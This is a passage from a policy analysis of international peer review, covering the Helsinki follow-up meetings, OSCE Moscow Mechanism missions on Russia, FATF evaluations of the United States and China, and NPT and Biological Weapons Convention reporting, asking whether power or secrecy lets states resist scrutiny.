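Soviet conduct was already getting worse when the second meeting opened. Time's *Killing the Spirit of Helsinki* reported that arrests of dissidents had soared and that monthly Jewish emigration had fallen from an average of 4,275 in 1979 to 1,625. JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration* says researchers for an American Jewish organisation concluded that Soviet leaders had decided on the cut in the summer of 1979, months before the invasion of Afghanistan, though many people blamed it on the quarrel between Washington and Moscow over the invasion.

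Soviet negotiators spent nine weeks trying to restrict the time for reviewing past conduct and gave way only after the Madrid meeting had begun. Over the next three years, the American delegation named 119 people in the Soviet Union and its allies, according to the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *The Madrid CSCE Review Meeting* (1983). More Western and neutral governments joined in than at Belgrade, partly because Soviet delegates resigned themselves to criticism instead of trying to intimidate the critics.

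The criticism did very little to help the people named. While the diplomats met, the Soviet authorities imprisoned more than 500 people for activities connected with the Helsinki promises. By September 1982, so few of the Moscow group's members were still free that they disbanded it. Activists still asked Western governments to publicise their cases, presumably because they thought silence would be worse.

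Both alliances wanted a new conference on military security, but the West would agree to one only if the concluding document also made progress on human rights. Martial law in Poland held up the talks for most of 1982. In July 1983 the Soviet Union unexpectedly dropped its opposition to a meeting of experts on human contacts, which made a deal possible. The 38-page document strengthened the wording on religion, trade unions and family reunification and referred obliquely to the monitors. The same month the ministers adopted it, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and in Madrid Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko defended shooting it down.

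Three months later, the British minister Malcolm Rifkind told Parliament that there was no evidence of any change in the Soviet record (Hansard's *USSR (Human Rights)*). Emigration reached its lowest point the next year. The West had used the security conference as a bargaining tool but had asked only for better promises in exchange, so once the document was agreed, Moscow could have its conference whether or not it kept them.

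### Vienna, 1986 to 1989

The U.S. Helsinki Commission's *Vienna Review Meeting of the CSCE* (1986) describes the opening of the third meeting as the most concentrated criticism of the Soviet bloc since 1975. The United States, Britain and Canada led the criticism. For the first time, the Soviet delegation came with gestures and promises meant to soften it, including a proposal to hold a human rights conference in Moscow. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, doubted that the Soviet Union's new image was real.

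In November 1986, the month the Vienna follow-up meeting opened, the Soviet government issued an emigration decree that it presented as a liberal reform but that tightened the rules, according to JTA's *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low*. The government let the physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile that December. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, welcomed his return but found no reduction in the number of political prisoners during Gorbachev's first 23 months in power.

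The improvement came after that. In February 1989 Warren Zimmermann, who had led the American delegation, told Congress that the Soviet Union had released over 600 of the roughly 750 political prisoners on an American list, including every Helsinki monitor (U.S. Helsinki Commission, *Implementation of the Helsinki Accords*, 1989). The Soviet Union had also stopped jamming foreign radio. But the hearing's chairman said that more than 130 people were still in prison for their beliefs, and *Advancing the Helsinki Process*, an article from the same year, put the number at close to 100. These counts come from critics of the Soviet Union, but those critics had every reason to complain if the releases were not genuine.

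The new concluding document was more specific than the earlier ones. It set time limits for deciding applications to rejoin relatives and protected people who monitored their government's compliance. It also let any state raise any case with any other at any time. It scheduled human rights conferences in Paris in 1989, Copenhagen in 1990 and Moscow in 1991.

The deadlines had an effect. The Russian scholar Andrei Zagorski (2006), in *The Clash between Moscow and the Human Dimension of the CSCE*, reports that Soviet officials re-examined 1,855 refused applications to leave within the required six months and approved 1,556 of them, or 84 per cent. Refusals on grounds of state secrecy went to a special parliamentary committee. The Ministry of Defence and the arms industry fiercely opposed a proposed five-year limit on how long people could be kept in the country because they knew secrets, and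 the law on leaving the country did not pass until May 1991.

The military's resistance fits the argument from secrecy, since it held out after other parts of the government had given in. But secrecy explains little else about these meetings. The monitors had made their cases public in the 1970s, and foreign governments knew the prisoners' names throughout the years Moscow refused to release them.

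### Why conduct improved

Some scholars give much of the credit to activists and the standards they invoked. Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Final Act changed the agenda of East-West relations and gave opposition movements a common platform, and so contributed directly to the fall of communism. Sarah Snyder's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011) describes how a cross-border network of activists persuaded governments in both blocs to take human rights seriously. The reviewer Arie Bloed points out that her claim is about this advocacy as well as the diplomatic process.

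The early history supports explanations that credit activists. Two weeks after the Final Act was signed, dissidents and Jewish activists in Moscow urged an American congresswoman, Millicent Fenwick, to press for its implementation. Her conversations with them helped lead to the creation of the U.S. Helsinki Commission, which helped make human rights the main American subject at the Belgrade meeting. Soviet citizens who had no recourse through courts or elections at home had found a way to influence their government through a foreign legislature. But activism does not explain when conditions improved, because the monitors were most active in the late 1970s and most of them were in prison or exile well before the improvement came.

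Michael Cotey Morgan's *The Final Act* (2018) emphasizes the diplomats more. In his account, Soviet leaders hoped the agreement would strengthen their bloc's legitimacy, but after nearly three years of negotiation they signed a text closer to Western ideas of order than to their own. This explains why critics had such useful promises to quote. But those promises were the same in 1983 as in 1988, so the text alone can't explain the change either.

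Gorbachev is the most obvious difference between the second meeting and the third. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *Offshoot of New Soviet Policy* attributed the rise in emigration to glasnost, his policy of openness. The Soviet economy was stagnating, the price of oil had collapsed in 1986, and he needed calmer relations with the West to reduce military spending. His arrival made improvement possible but did not guarantee it, since he had been in power for almost two years before many prisoners were released, and emigration fell in 1986.

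Much of the bargaining also took place outside Vienna. When Shultz visited Moscow in April 1987, the two governments set up joint groups to work through individual cases, according to the Wende Museum's *The Emigration Process from 1987 to 1989*. Zimmermann told Congress that another official, Richard Schifter, had handled the details of the prisoner list directly with Soviet officials. Zimmermann's Soviet counterpart in Vienna could only repeat what Moscow had already told the Americans elsewhere. Although Zimmermann had every reason to praise his own delegation, he conceded that its criticism "was not the main incentive for Eastern changes". He did think that constant exposure had played a part.

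Zagorski describes how that part may have worked. Reformers in Moscow cited CSCE commitments in their disputes with conservatives, much as State Department lawyers later used the torture committee's questions in Washington. In January 1989 the Politburo, the party's ruling body, recommended that ministries carry out the Vienna commitments at once. Someone removed the recommendation from the public announcement a few hours later, but Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had it put back before the evening news. The reformers did not always win. That April, while Shevardnadze and Gorbachev were in London, their colleagues approved a new criminal offence of defaming the state.

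The behaviour of the Soviet Union's weaker allies seems to count against the argument from power. Romania, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Bulgaria faced the same review and resisted it harder than the Soviet Union did. Romania declared that it was not bound by the Vienna document immediately after agreeing to it, and Czechoslovakia sentenced the playwright Václav Havel to nine months in prison a few weeks later. The four countries' leaders may have feared losing power if they relaxed control, and they did lose it soon afterwards. A defender of the argument from power could answer that the Soviet Union was weakening and needed Western cooperation more than it had in 1980. In that case, how much the government wanted from its critics at the time mattered more than its size and nuclear weapons.

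### What the West could withhold

Linkage means agreeing on one issue only if there is progress on another. At Vienna, Moscow wanted talks on reducing conventional forces in Europe. It also wanted the human rights conference, which the Politburo later welcomed as a sign of trust in Gorbachev's reforms. The West could hold up both because the concluding document needed every state's consent.

In December 1987 the Los Angeles Times' *Hard Bargaining Expected at Helsinki Review Conference in ’88* reported that Western governments would agree to the arms talks only after new commitments on contacts between people and on economic cooperation, and to the Moscow conference only after the release of all Soviet political prisoners. The second condition was the important change from Madrid, because it required action before agreement. It also added an outside penalty to criticism that had previously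 caused Moscow mainly embarrassment.

The West settled for less than it wanted. Senator Dennis DeConcini asked Zimmermann whether Moscow would have let out more of the people it had long barred from leaving if the West had held firm for a few more weeks. Zimmermann thought that Western leverage had peaked in December 1988 and January 1989, and that the Soviet Union might have offered less if it had lost patience. Western governments also wanted the arms talks, so they could not credibly refuse them indefinitely.

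The United States and Britain kept some leverage after signing, because the Moscow conference was the last of the three and they said they would reconsider attending if Gorbachev did not keep his assurances. According to Zagorski, they and Canada had also set other conditions, including new legislation and access for Soviet human rights groups. Even so, by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had not fully met its Vienna commitments in most areas.

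Trade pressure has a less convincing record. The Jackson-Vanik amendment, an American law in force from 1975, denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. Its supporters credited it with the release of tens of thousands of Jews. But the law was in force both when emigration peaked in 1979 and when it almost stopped, so it cannot by itself explain either. It may have given Soviet leaders a reason to let people go, but only when those leaders thought they could get better trade terms.

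The Vienna meeting coincided with Gorbachev's reforms, so nobody can separate the effect of linkage from that of Gorbachev. The comparison with Madrid at least shows that linkage fails when the critics settle for promises. Criticism was still necessary to the bargain, because it supplied the names on the list and the standard that Moscow had to meet.

### Expert missions on Russia since 2022

The CSCE's 1991 Moscow conference established the Moscow Mechanism, which allows a group of states to send independent experts to investigate human rights concerns. The CSCE became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, other members have repeatedly used the mechanism against Russia.

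The 2025 mission examined Russia's treatment of Ukrainian prisoners of war. Forty-one states invoked the Moscow Mechanism on 24 July, and the three experts presented their findings on 25 September (OSCE, 2025). The UK government's *Moscow Mechanism report to address treatment of Ukrainian Prisoners of War* (2025) explains that the states asked Ukraine, not Russia, for an invitation. Moscow therefore could not block the investigation, which is an advantage over the old follow-up meetings, where the Soviet Union could veto every conclusion.

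Russia refused to cooperate. The experts still found widespread and systematic ill-treatment that may amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine welcomes OSCE findings on Russia’s abuse of POWs*. Both of the usual explanations apply here, since a great power was withholding evidence about a military matter, but its secrecy only made the finding harder to reach and did not prevent it.

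There is little sign that the reports have changed Russian conduct. Earlier missions had investigated the deportation of Ukrainian children and the detention of civilians. In its response to the 2025 report, the UK government still called on Russia to end both and to free three OSCE employees it had held for more than three years. Tribunal for Putin, a Ukrainian coalition that records war crimes, values the missions for documenting violations. This documentation may help later prosecutions even if it protects nobody now.

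The critics have nothing comparable to the Moscow conference to offer Russia. Western sanctions are far heavier than anything the Soviet Union faced in 1986, but governments imposed them over the invasion and would not lift them if Russia treated prisoners better. An offer of linkage might also fail today, because Russia is fighting a war that its leaders consider vital, while Gorbachev was looking for a way out of a confrontation. Most of the Ukrainian prisoners who have come home were freed in exchanges that Kyiv and Moscow negotiated because each held people the other wanted back.

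## Money-laundering reviews of the United States and China

At Vienna, Western governments had to improvise a penalty by holding back talks that Moscow wanted. FATF has a standing penalty, a public list that can make banks wary of a whole country. Its reviews of the United States and China help to separate the effects of power from those of secrecy, because both countries are great powers but the reviews mostly cover subjects that involve no military secrets, such as how a government registers companies or supervises estate agents.

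### Ratings, follow-up and lists

FATF rates a country's laws and its results separately. For the laws, assessors mark the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each of the 40 Recommendations. For the results, they rate effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 "immediate outcomes", such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money. A country can pass an excellent law and still get a low effectiveness rating if nobody applies it.

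Countries that need major improvements go into enhanced follow-up, which means more intensive reporting to FATF. In the current round, they also get a roadmap of Key Recommended Actions to complete within three years. Enhanced follow-up does not itself require banks to do anything.

FATF puts pressure on countries through two lists. The grey list covers countries that have agreed to a plan to fix their shortcomings, and the blacklist covers those against which FATF calls for extra checks or countermeasures. In October 2026 the blacklist consisted of Iran, North Korea and Burma, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, told American banks to consider FATF's stance towards listed countries when they reviewed their own procedures. A good part of the lists' force comes from the United States,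 because so much international business passes through dollar accounts.

A country's ratings determine whether FATF considers listing it. Low effectiveness on six of the 11 outcomes is enough, as is low effectiveness on two if the country also scores low or moderate on at least seven of the other nine. Poor legal ratings can also be enough. The country then has a year to make progress before FATF's members decide whether to list it. At least until that decision, the rule based on scores leaves less room for favouritism than there is in aid cuts, where donors often spare their friends.

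### Who owns American companies

A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Suppose a drug trafficker pays an agent to form a company, and the company buys a flat. The public record may list the agent but not the trafficker, so a detective who traces the flat to the company can get no further.

FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) found serious gaps in the authorities' access to ownership information and rated the United States non-compliant on Recommendation 24, which covers company ownership. The matching effectiveness outcome was the only one of the 11 outcomes rated low. The evaluation was otherwise favourable, especially on terrorist financing, where it found American investigators and sanctions highly effective. FATF put the country into enhanced follow-up.

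Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, which became law when Congress overrode President Trump's veto, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) recounts. The Act required companies to tell FinCEN who exercised substantial control over them or owned at least 25 per cent. It exempted 23 kinds of organisation, mostly ones that other regulators already supervised. Reporting began in January 2024.

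FATF raised the legal rating less than three months later. Its *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2024) describes the new rules, which required companies to report changes within 30 days and FinCEN to keep the information in a secure non-public database. Wilful offenders faced penalties of up to $500 a day and two years in prison. FATF found that some minor gaps remained but moved the United States up two grades, from non-compliant to largely compliant. The analysis covered only the law, not its effectiveness. According to FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024), the country then met or largely met 32 of the 40 Recommendations.

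A year after the upgrade, the Treasury abandoned most of the system. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted domestic companies and all American owners from reporting. The exemption covered over 99 per cent of the entities that had previously had to report, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, but only their non-American owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

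| Date | What happened | Legal rating | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | FATF adopts its evaluation | Non-compliant | Low |
| January 2021 | Congress passes the Corporate Transparency Act | Non-compliant | Low |
| January 2024 | Companies begin reporting | Non-compliant | Low |
| March 2024 | FATF reassesses the law | Largely compliant | Low (not reassessed) |
| March 2025 | The Treasury exempts domestic companies | Largely compliant | Low |
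| August 2026 | The exemption becomes permanent | Largely compliant | Low |
| December 2026 | FATF publishes its new evaluation | Partially compliant | Low |

The table shows a weakness of periodic review. The United States kept its improved legal rating for 20 months after removing the main reason for the improvement. The effectiveness rating remained more accurate because ownership information had never been good enough to justify raising it.

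### The evaluation of December 2026

FATF's new evaluation of the United States, published on 1 December, covers the measures in force when the assessors visited in March 2026 (FATF, 2026). In *FATF US evaluation 2026*, Pycraft (2026), who writes on offshore finance, reports that effectiveness was high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes and that the country met or largely met 30 of the 40 Recommendations. FATF rated effectiveness low on company ownership and on the supervision of businesses outside finance. Lawyers, accountants and estate agents still have no comprehensive duty to guard against money laundering.

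The ownership rule was meant to cover 32 million companies, but the assessors estimated that 11,667 foreign companies a year would now report. They acknowledged that American investigators can identify owners in complex cases. But the information is scattered and slow to obtain, which makes it hard to search systematically for the companies behind fraud, drug trafficking or sanctions evasion. They also found that the United States had not shown that the narrower rule was proportionate to the risk.

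FATF's required actions directly address the disputed policy. The United States has three years to give federal authorities timely access to accurate ownership information on domestic companies and to remove the exemption for Americans. Counted from the report's adoption in October 2026, the deadline falls after the present administration ends, so a different president may decide how to respond.

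The Treasury emphasised the good ratings. On 6 November, after FATF had adopted the report but before the public could read it, the Treasury announced that FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system, which was accurate for most of the outcomes. *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (PYMNTS, 2026) gave more prominence to the gaps, though it also described the system as mature and highly capable. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) interpreted the same evaluation as finding that the country was falling short. A government can find plenty to quote in a report with 51 ratings, as it can in a long list of UPR recommendations.

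The totals have barely changed in ten years. In 2016 the United States also met or largely met 30 Recommendations, and its effectiveness was rated high or substantial on eight outcomes. The comparison is rough, because FATF has since tightened its standard on company ownership and now rates the supervision of non-financial businesses separately from that of banks. The new categories may therefore partly explain the extra low rating. But the complaint about lawyers and estate agents is the same as in 2016, and in 2024 the United States was still non-compliant with three Recommendations on such businesses, despite enhanced follow-up.

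The United States may soon be further from compliance than it was in March 2026. Before the exemption, FinCEN had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies. It now plans to delete the information they contain about Americans. According to Pycraft, FinCEN cites privacy and information security as its reasons, and has asked the National Archives for permission to dispose of the records. A later government that wanted to restore the system would have to collect the reports again.

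### What part FATF played in the American law

FATF had criticised American company secrecy long before 2016. Its 2006 evaluation gave US law on the subject the lowest rating, and Senator Carl Levin introduced a bill to require ownership information in 2008. Congress took more than 12 years after that to pass such a law, so the bad rating was evidently not enough to make it act.

The main change in those years was in the coalition behind the bill. Police organisations and prosecutors had long wanted the names of owners for their investigations. Banks became more interested after a Treasury rule required them to identify the owners of corporate customers from May 2018. A government database could help them do this, and Sanneh (2026), in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, reports that they had hoped to use it. The US Chamber of Commerce, a powerful opponent, dropped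 its opposition in 2020, but small-business groups still opposed the bill.

FATF gave these supporters an argument. The Act lists five reasons why federal legislation is needed, and bringing the United States into compliance with international standards comes last, after national security and law enforcement. Congress similarly borrowed an international rule from the Convention against Torture for the Detainee Treatment Act, for mainly domestic reasons. FATF's rating probably helped define what an adequate law would look like, but nothing shows that Congress would have rejected the bill without it.

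An approaching evaluation can also help officials who already favour reform. In October 2024 the Biden administration's Treasury Department said in *FATF Completes Fourth Round of Mutual Evaluations* (2024) that it was pursuing reforms "in advance of" the American evaluation. The Trump administration, facing the same evaluation, instead announced the exemption a year before the assessors arrived and made it permanent two months before FATF's members discussed the assessors' report. It could have waited, which suggests that it was not very worried about a bad rating.

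Domestic criticism was no more effective. GAO recommended that the Treasury look for ways to address the risks the exemption created, but the Treasury disagreed. In June 2026 the OECD, whose members include most of America's closest allies, asked for better ownership information, as Bloomberg Law's *OECD Asks US for Progress on Beneficial Ownership Information* (2026) reports. A new Congress or court could still change the outcome. According to *FACT Sheets*, from the FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns for financial transparency, court decisions, congressional action and enforcement priorities will shape the American response.

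### China's repairs

FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in the People's Republic of China* (2019) found the same two gaps. Chinese authorities had no effective way to get accurate and current information on who owned companies. They also did not effectively supervise businesses outside finance, which almost never reported suspicious transactions.

In the financial sector, fines for breaking the money-laundering rules averaged about 41 million yuan (roughly $6 million) a year, while China's banks held assets of 252 trillion yuan. FATF considered the fines too small to deter violations. It also found that China was slow to freeze the assets of people and organisations under UN sanctions, and that the duty to freeze these assets did not apply to everyone.

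When FATF assessors examined whether China was enforcing financial sanctions related to Iran's weapons programmes, they wrote that the authorities had not provided enough information to establish any degree of implementation. FATF counts missing evidence against a country, so withholding information hurts its evaluation even though the information stays secret. In a UN review, by contrast, a government that withholds evidence can leave the experts unable to reach a conclusion.

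FATF published three follow-up reports on China between 2020 and 2022, but the larger legal changes came later. In November 2024, China began requiring companies to file information on their beneficial owners, around the time the United States stopped collecting such information. Existing firms had a year to comply, and some small firms were exempt. A revised Anti-Money Laundering Law took effect on 1 January 2025. It extends duties to estate agents, property developers, law firms, accountants and dealers in precious metals, and it requires every organisation and individual to apply asset freezes. These provisions closely match the 2019 criticisms.

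The match does not prove that FATF caused the reforms. China was already planning an ownership register when the assessors visited in 2018, and it had strong reasons to want one. Corruption was a major source of illegal money, suspects had fled abroad, and the authorities had recovered 8.64 billion yuan from more than 90 countries between 2014 and 2016. The Communist Party also has reasons unrelated to international standards to want a law that gives the police more information about private wealth. FATF may have supplied the details of reforms that China's leaders wanted anyway.

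Simmons's theory suggests that the United States would change more than China. But here, independent courts and the freedom to organise also helped the opponents of compliance. American business owners lobbied and sued to keep their details from the government, and many asked FinCEN to delete what they had already filed. Chinese business owners had no comparable way to resist. Reviewers need allies among the public when they ask a government to restrain its police, but they may meet less resistance in an authoritarian state when they ask it to collect more information.

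China's new law has not yet been shown to work in practice. The current round of evaluations gives more weight to results than to legal texts, and the American case shows that a good legal rating can mean little. A register is of limited use if owners file under the names of relatives or employees, which the 2019 assessors thought was fairly easy under China's existing company registration rules.

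### Whether banks enforce the lists

In *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the political scientist Julia Morse argues that governments care about FATF's lists because banks enforce them, so FATF does not have to punish anyone itself. Banks see a listed country as risky, and mistakes could bring fines from their own regulators. They therefore ask more questions, process payments more slowly and charge more, or turn some customers away. Businesses in the listed country then press their government to fix the problem.

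Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024) doubt that banks enforce the lists in this way. The disagreement matters to anyone who would copy FATF for AI, because a list that markets don't enforce is only a more formal way to shame countries.

The best-known estimate supports Morse's view. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold (2021) found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP after a country joined the grey list. At that average, a country with an economy of $50 billion would lose $3.8 billion of inflows, a far bigger penalty than most of the aid cuts described earlier.

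Such estimates face the same difficulty as the studies of naming and shaming. FATF lists countries with weak institutions, and investors may be leaving those countries for other reasons. A bank may also have spotted the problem long before FATF did, and would then learn little from the listing. Few countries are listed, and each is affected by its own political crises and commodity prices.

Reform after a listing doesn't show that banks penalized the country either. A finance minister might act because banks have already raised their charges, because he fears they will, or because he is embarrassed to be on a list with North Korea. Only the first reason requires banks to have acted. To distinguish among the three, researchers would need to know what banks charged and what business they refused before and after the listing, and whether governments acted sooner where their banks depended more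 on foreign ones. Fear could make the lists effective even if Case-Ruchala and Nance are right about the banks, though perhaps only until governments noticed that listed countries suffered little.

The United States has little reason to worry on either view. It has never been on a FATF list, and FATF does not instruct banks to treat countries in enhanced follow-up differently. Even if FATF listed it, an international bank could hardly stop dealing in dollars. China has more to fear from extra checks on its banks, but the resulting delays would also hurt its trading partners.

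### Great powers and the lists

The United States is far from meeting FATF's scoring rule for a listing. Two of its eleven ratings are low, and the rule would require at least seven of the other nine to be low or moderate, but none is. A small country with the same ratings would also avoid a listing, so the lack of a US listing is not evidence that FATF made an exception for a powerful member.

The rule still indirectly favours large, rich states, because a government that can pay for thousands of skilled investigators can compensate for gaps it does not want to close. Bolivia is on FATF's grey list of June 2026. Its action plan requires it to supervise estate agents, lawyers and accountants and to punish breaches of the rules on company ownership, the same areas in which the United States scores worst. But Bolivia must also improve its money-laundering investigations, whereas the United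 States is strong at investigation.

Russia is the only great power FATF has listed. FATF put it on an earlier blacklist in June 2000, when the country was still recovering from its 1998 financial crisis and wanted foreign investment. A year later FATF threatened countermeasures unless Russia passed a serious law against money laundering by the end of September 2001. Russia adopted one that August and set up a financial intelligence agency. FATF removed it from the list in October 2002 and admitted it as a member in 2003.

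Russia's listing is the clearest case in which an outside penalty seems to have changed a great power's behavior, and it complicates the argument that power shields states from peer pressure. Russia had nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the Security Council, but it needed capital and was not yet a member of the FATF, which was judging it. China was in a similar position a few years later, although it was not listed. Its first anti-money-laundering law took effect in January 2007, and it joined the FATF that June. Both governments had something to gain from admission, as the Soviet Union had from the Moscow conference.

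Membership made Russia harder to list. FATF suspended Russia over the war in Ukraine on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion. It had never suspended a member before. Politicsweb's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 22-24 February 2023* (2023) records that FATF put South Africa on the grey list at the same meeting. South Africa had rushed through a package of new laws two months earlier but had not done enough, and it faced extra scrutiny from banks. Russia lost its place in FATF's meetings, but FATF has not blacklisted it despite Ukraine's repeated requests.

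The difference could have an innocent explanation, since a country can invade its neighbour and still supervise its banks competently. But listing also requires consensus. Russia lost its own vote when it was suspended, but Brazil, China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, which are on friendly terms with it, remain members, and any of them could block a listing.

Other governments can avoid that obstacle. The European Union normally follows FATF's lists, but in December 2025 the European Commission decided to add Russia to the EU's own list of high-risk countries. Banks in the EU must apply extra checks to business with listed countries, whether or not FATF's members agree. But by then Western sanctions had already cut most large Russian banks off from European finance, so Russia had much less access to lose from a listing than it had in 2000.

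## Reviews of weapons and military activity

Reviews of weapons cannot avoid military secrets, whereas FATF's reviews of the United States and China largely could. In several weapons reviews, great powers and small states answer the same questions, which helps to show how much power matters when the subject is defence.

### Promises to report on nuclear disarmament

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Article VI commits them to pursue disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civil nuclear sites to verify this. The treaty does not require the five to open their weapons to inspection. According to a conference text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it also contains no specific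 accountability mechanism for disarmament.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it about every five years. *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026) traces the pressure for reports to 1995, when the non-nuclear members gave up some of their leverage by extending the treaty indefinitely and wanted closer scrutiny of the five nuclear-armed members in exchange. The 2000 conference agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament, and the 2010 conference agreed on a 64-point action plan.

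| Agreed in | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Bring the treaty banning nuclear tests into force | Not in force; Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| 2000 | Negotiate a ban on making nuclear material for weapons within five years | Negotiations never began |
| 2000 | Preserve the treaty limiting missile defences | The United States left it in 2002 |
| 2000 | Report regularly on disarmament | More reports up to 2005, then fewer |
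| 2010 | Report on the action plan from 2014 | All five nuclear powers reported |
| 2010 | Develop a standard form for the five | Shared headings in 2013, but reports still hard to compare |

The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states did better at reporting than at disarming. The American stockpile fell from 5,113 warheads in September 2009 to 3,750 in September 2020, but nothing suggests that the NPT's reviews caused the cuts. Governments can also stop disclosing such figures whenever they like. Britain published its total in 2010, then in 2021 raised the ceiling on its stockpile and stopped giving figures for its operational warheads.

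China and Russia cite security to justify disclosing little. China argues that how much openness is acceptable depends on the size of a country's forces, and the argument has some merit. Suppose an attacker can destroy nine in ten of the missiles it can locate. A state with 1,000 missiles would have 100 left to strike back with, but a state with 100 would have only ten. Yet Britain and France have disclosed more than China, despite having fewer warheads. Both keep most of their warheads for submarines, and knowing the total number of warheads does not help an enemy find the submarines.

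Russia and the United States have shown each other far more than either discloses in its NPT reports. Under New START, a 2010 treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, they exchanged data on missiles and bombers, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. A joint commission met to settle questions about compliance. Hartwell and Spilman note that the two countries negotiated such measures only after their arsenals became roughly equal in the early 1970s. Like the INF Treaty, New START shows that secrecy can be overcome if each side gets equivalent information in return. But the arrangement depended on good relations. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, Russia suspended the treaty in 2023 over the war in Ukraine, and it expired in 2026.

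### Three conferences without agreement

The last three NPT review conferences ended without an agreed document. In 2015 the United States objected to a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear power station its troops had occupied. The main obstacle in May 2026 was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Washington insisted on the sentence and Iran would not accept it. Iran also wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

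Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that NPT review conferences should not focus on regional issues. But even a deal in 2026 would have required little of the five nuclear powers. While they accused one another of building up arsenals and avoiding talks, they worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final version no longer contained criticism of the expansion of arsenals, or language on no first use and a successor to New START. InDepthNews (2026) adds that the last revisions dropped a requirement for "equal" transparency among the five.

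Secrecy explains little of this, because a promise not to use nuclear weapons first does not reveal to a rival where they are. The five nuclear-weapon states wanted to keep their freedom of action, and the consensus rule let them do so. That rule also protects weaker states, as Iran showed.

The only real change to the review itself in the failed draft was that members would discuss the nuclear powers' reports with them in person at the next conference, in 2031. China, Russia and Iran had already rejected similar recommendations in 2023. The United States had said it would support such discussions only if all five nuclear powers took part. On the last day it proposed adopting the draft's section on strengthening the review separately, but Russia and China objected. Russia's foreign ministry said afterwards that the lack of a final document was no tragedy, according to RIA Novosti.

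### Yearly declarations on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed instead to send one another yearly declarations. These now cover high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, research publications, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. Members with nothing to declare are supposed to report that too.

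Small states file their confidence-building reports less reliably than great powers do. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) shows that China and Russia filed every year from 2017 to 2021. About 80 members, including Fiji, Malawi and Saint Lucia, filed nothing in that period. This is the reverse of what the argument from power predicts, and the likely reason is administrative. Officials told the unit, the convention's small secretariat, that they lacked staff, technical knowledge or the legal authority to get information from other ministries. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Bhutan, Liechtenstein and Malta also filed every year.

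Training has helped more members file declarations. They filed 92 in 2021 and 113 in 2024, when about 60 per cent of members filed. According to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), the number of states that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. It is evidently easier to fix a shortage of staff to prepare declarations than a reluctance to reveal secrets.

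A declaration puts pressure on a government only if somebody reads it and can tell whether it is true. The secretariat has no mandate to analyse the contents. When it surveyed about 60 of the officials who handle the declarations, only 7 per cent said they regularly looked at those of other countries, and 29 per cent said they never did. About two thirds of the 2025 declarations were closed to the public, so outside experts could not read them either. Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 specialists for *BWC confidence-building measures* and conclude that the declarations have not meaningfully increased confidence that states are complying. Another reason, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), is that the declarations contain too little detail for anyone to judge compliance.

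### The Soviet programme and the rejected protocol

The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. In the 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug business while developing weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Moscow began filing yearly declarations in 1987 but omitted the weapons work from them.

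The review process did not uncover the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, and the British and American governments then pressed Gorbachev about the programme, mostly in private. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Russia agreed that year to reciprocal visits with the United States and Britain, but the visits ended in mutual complaints, and Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to the two countries.

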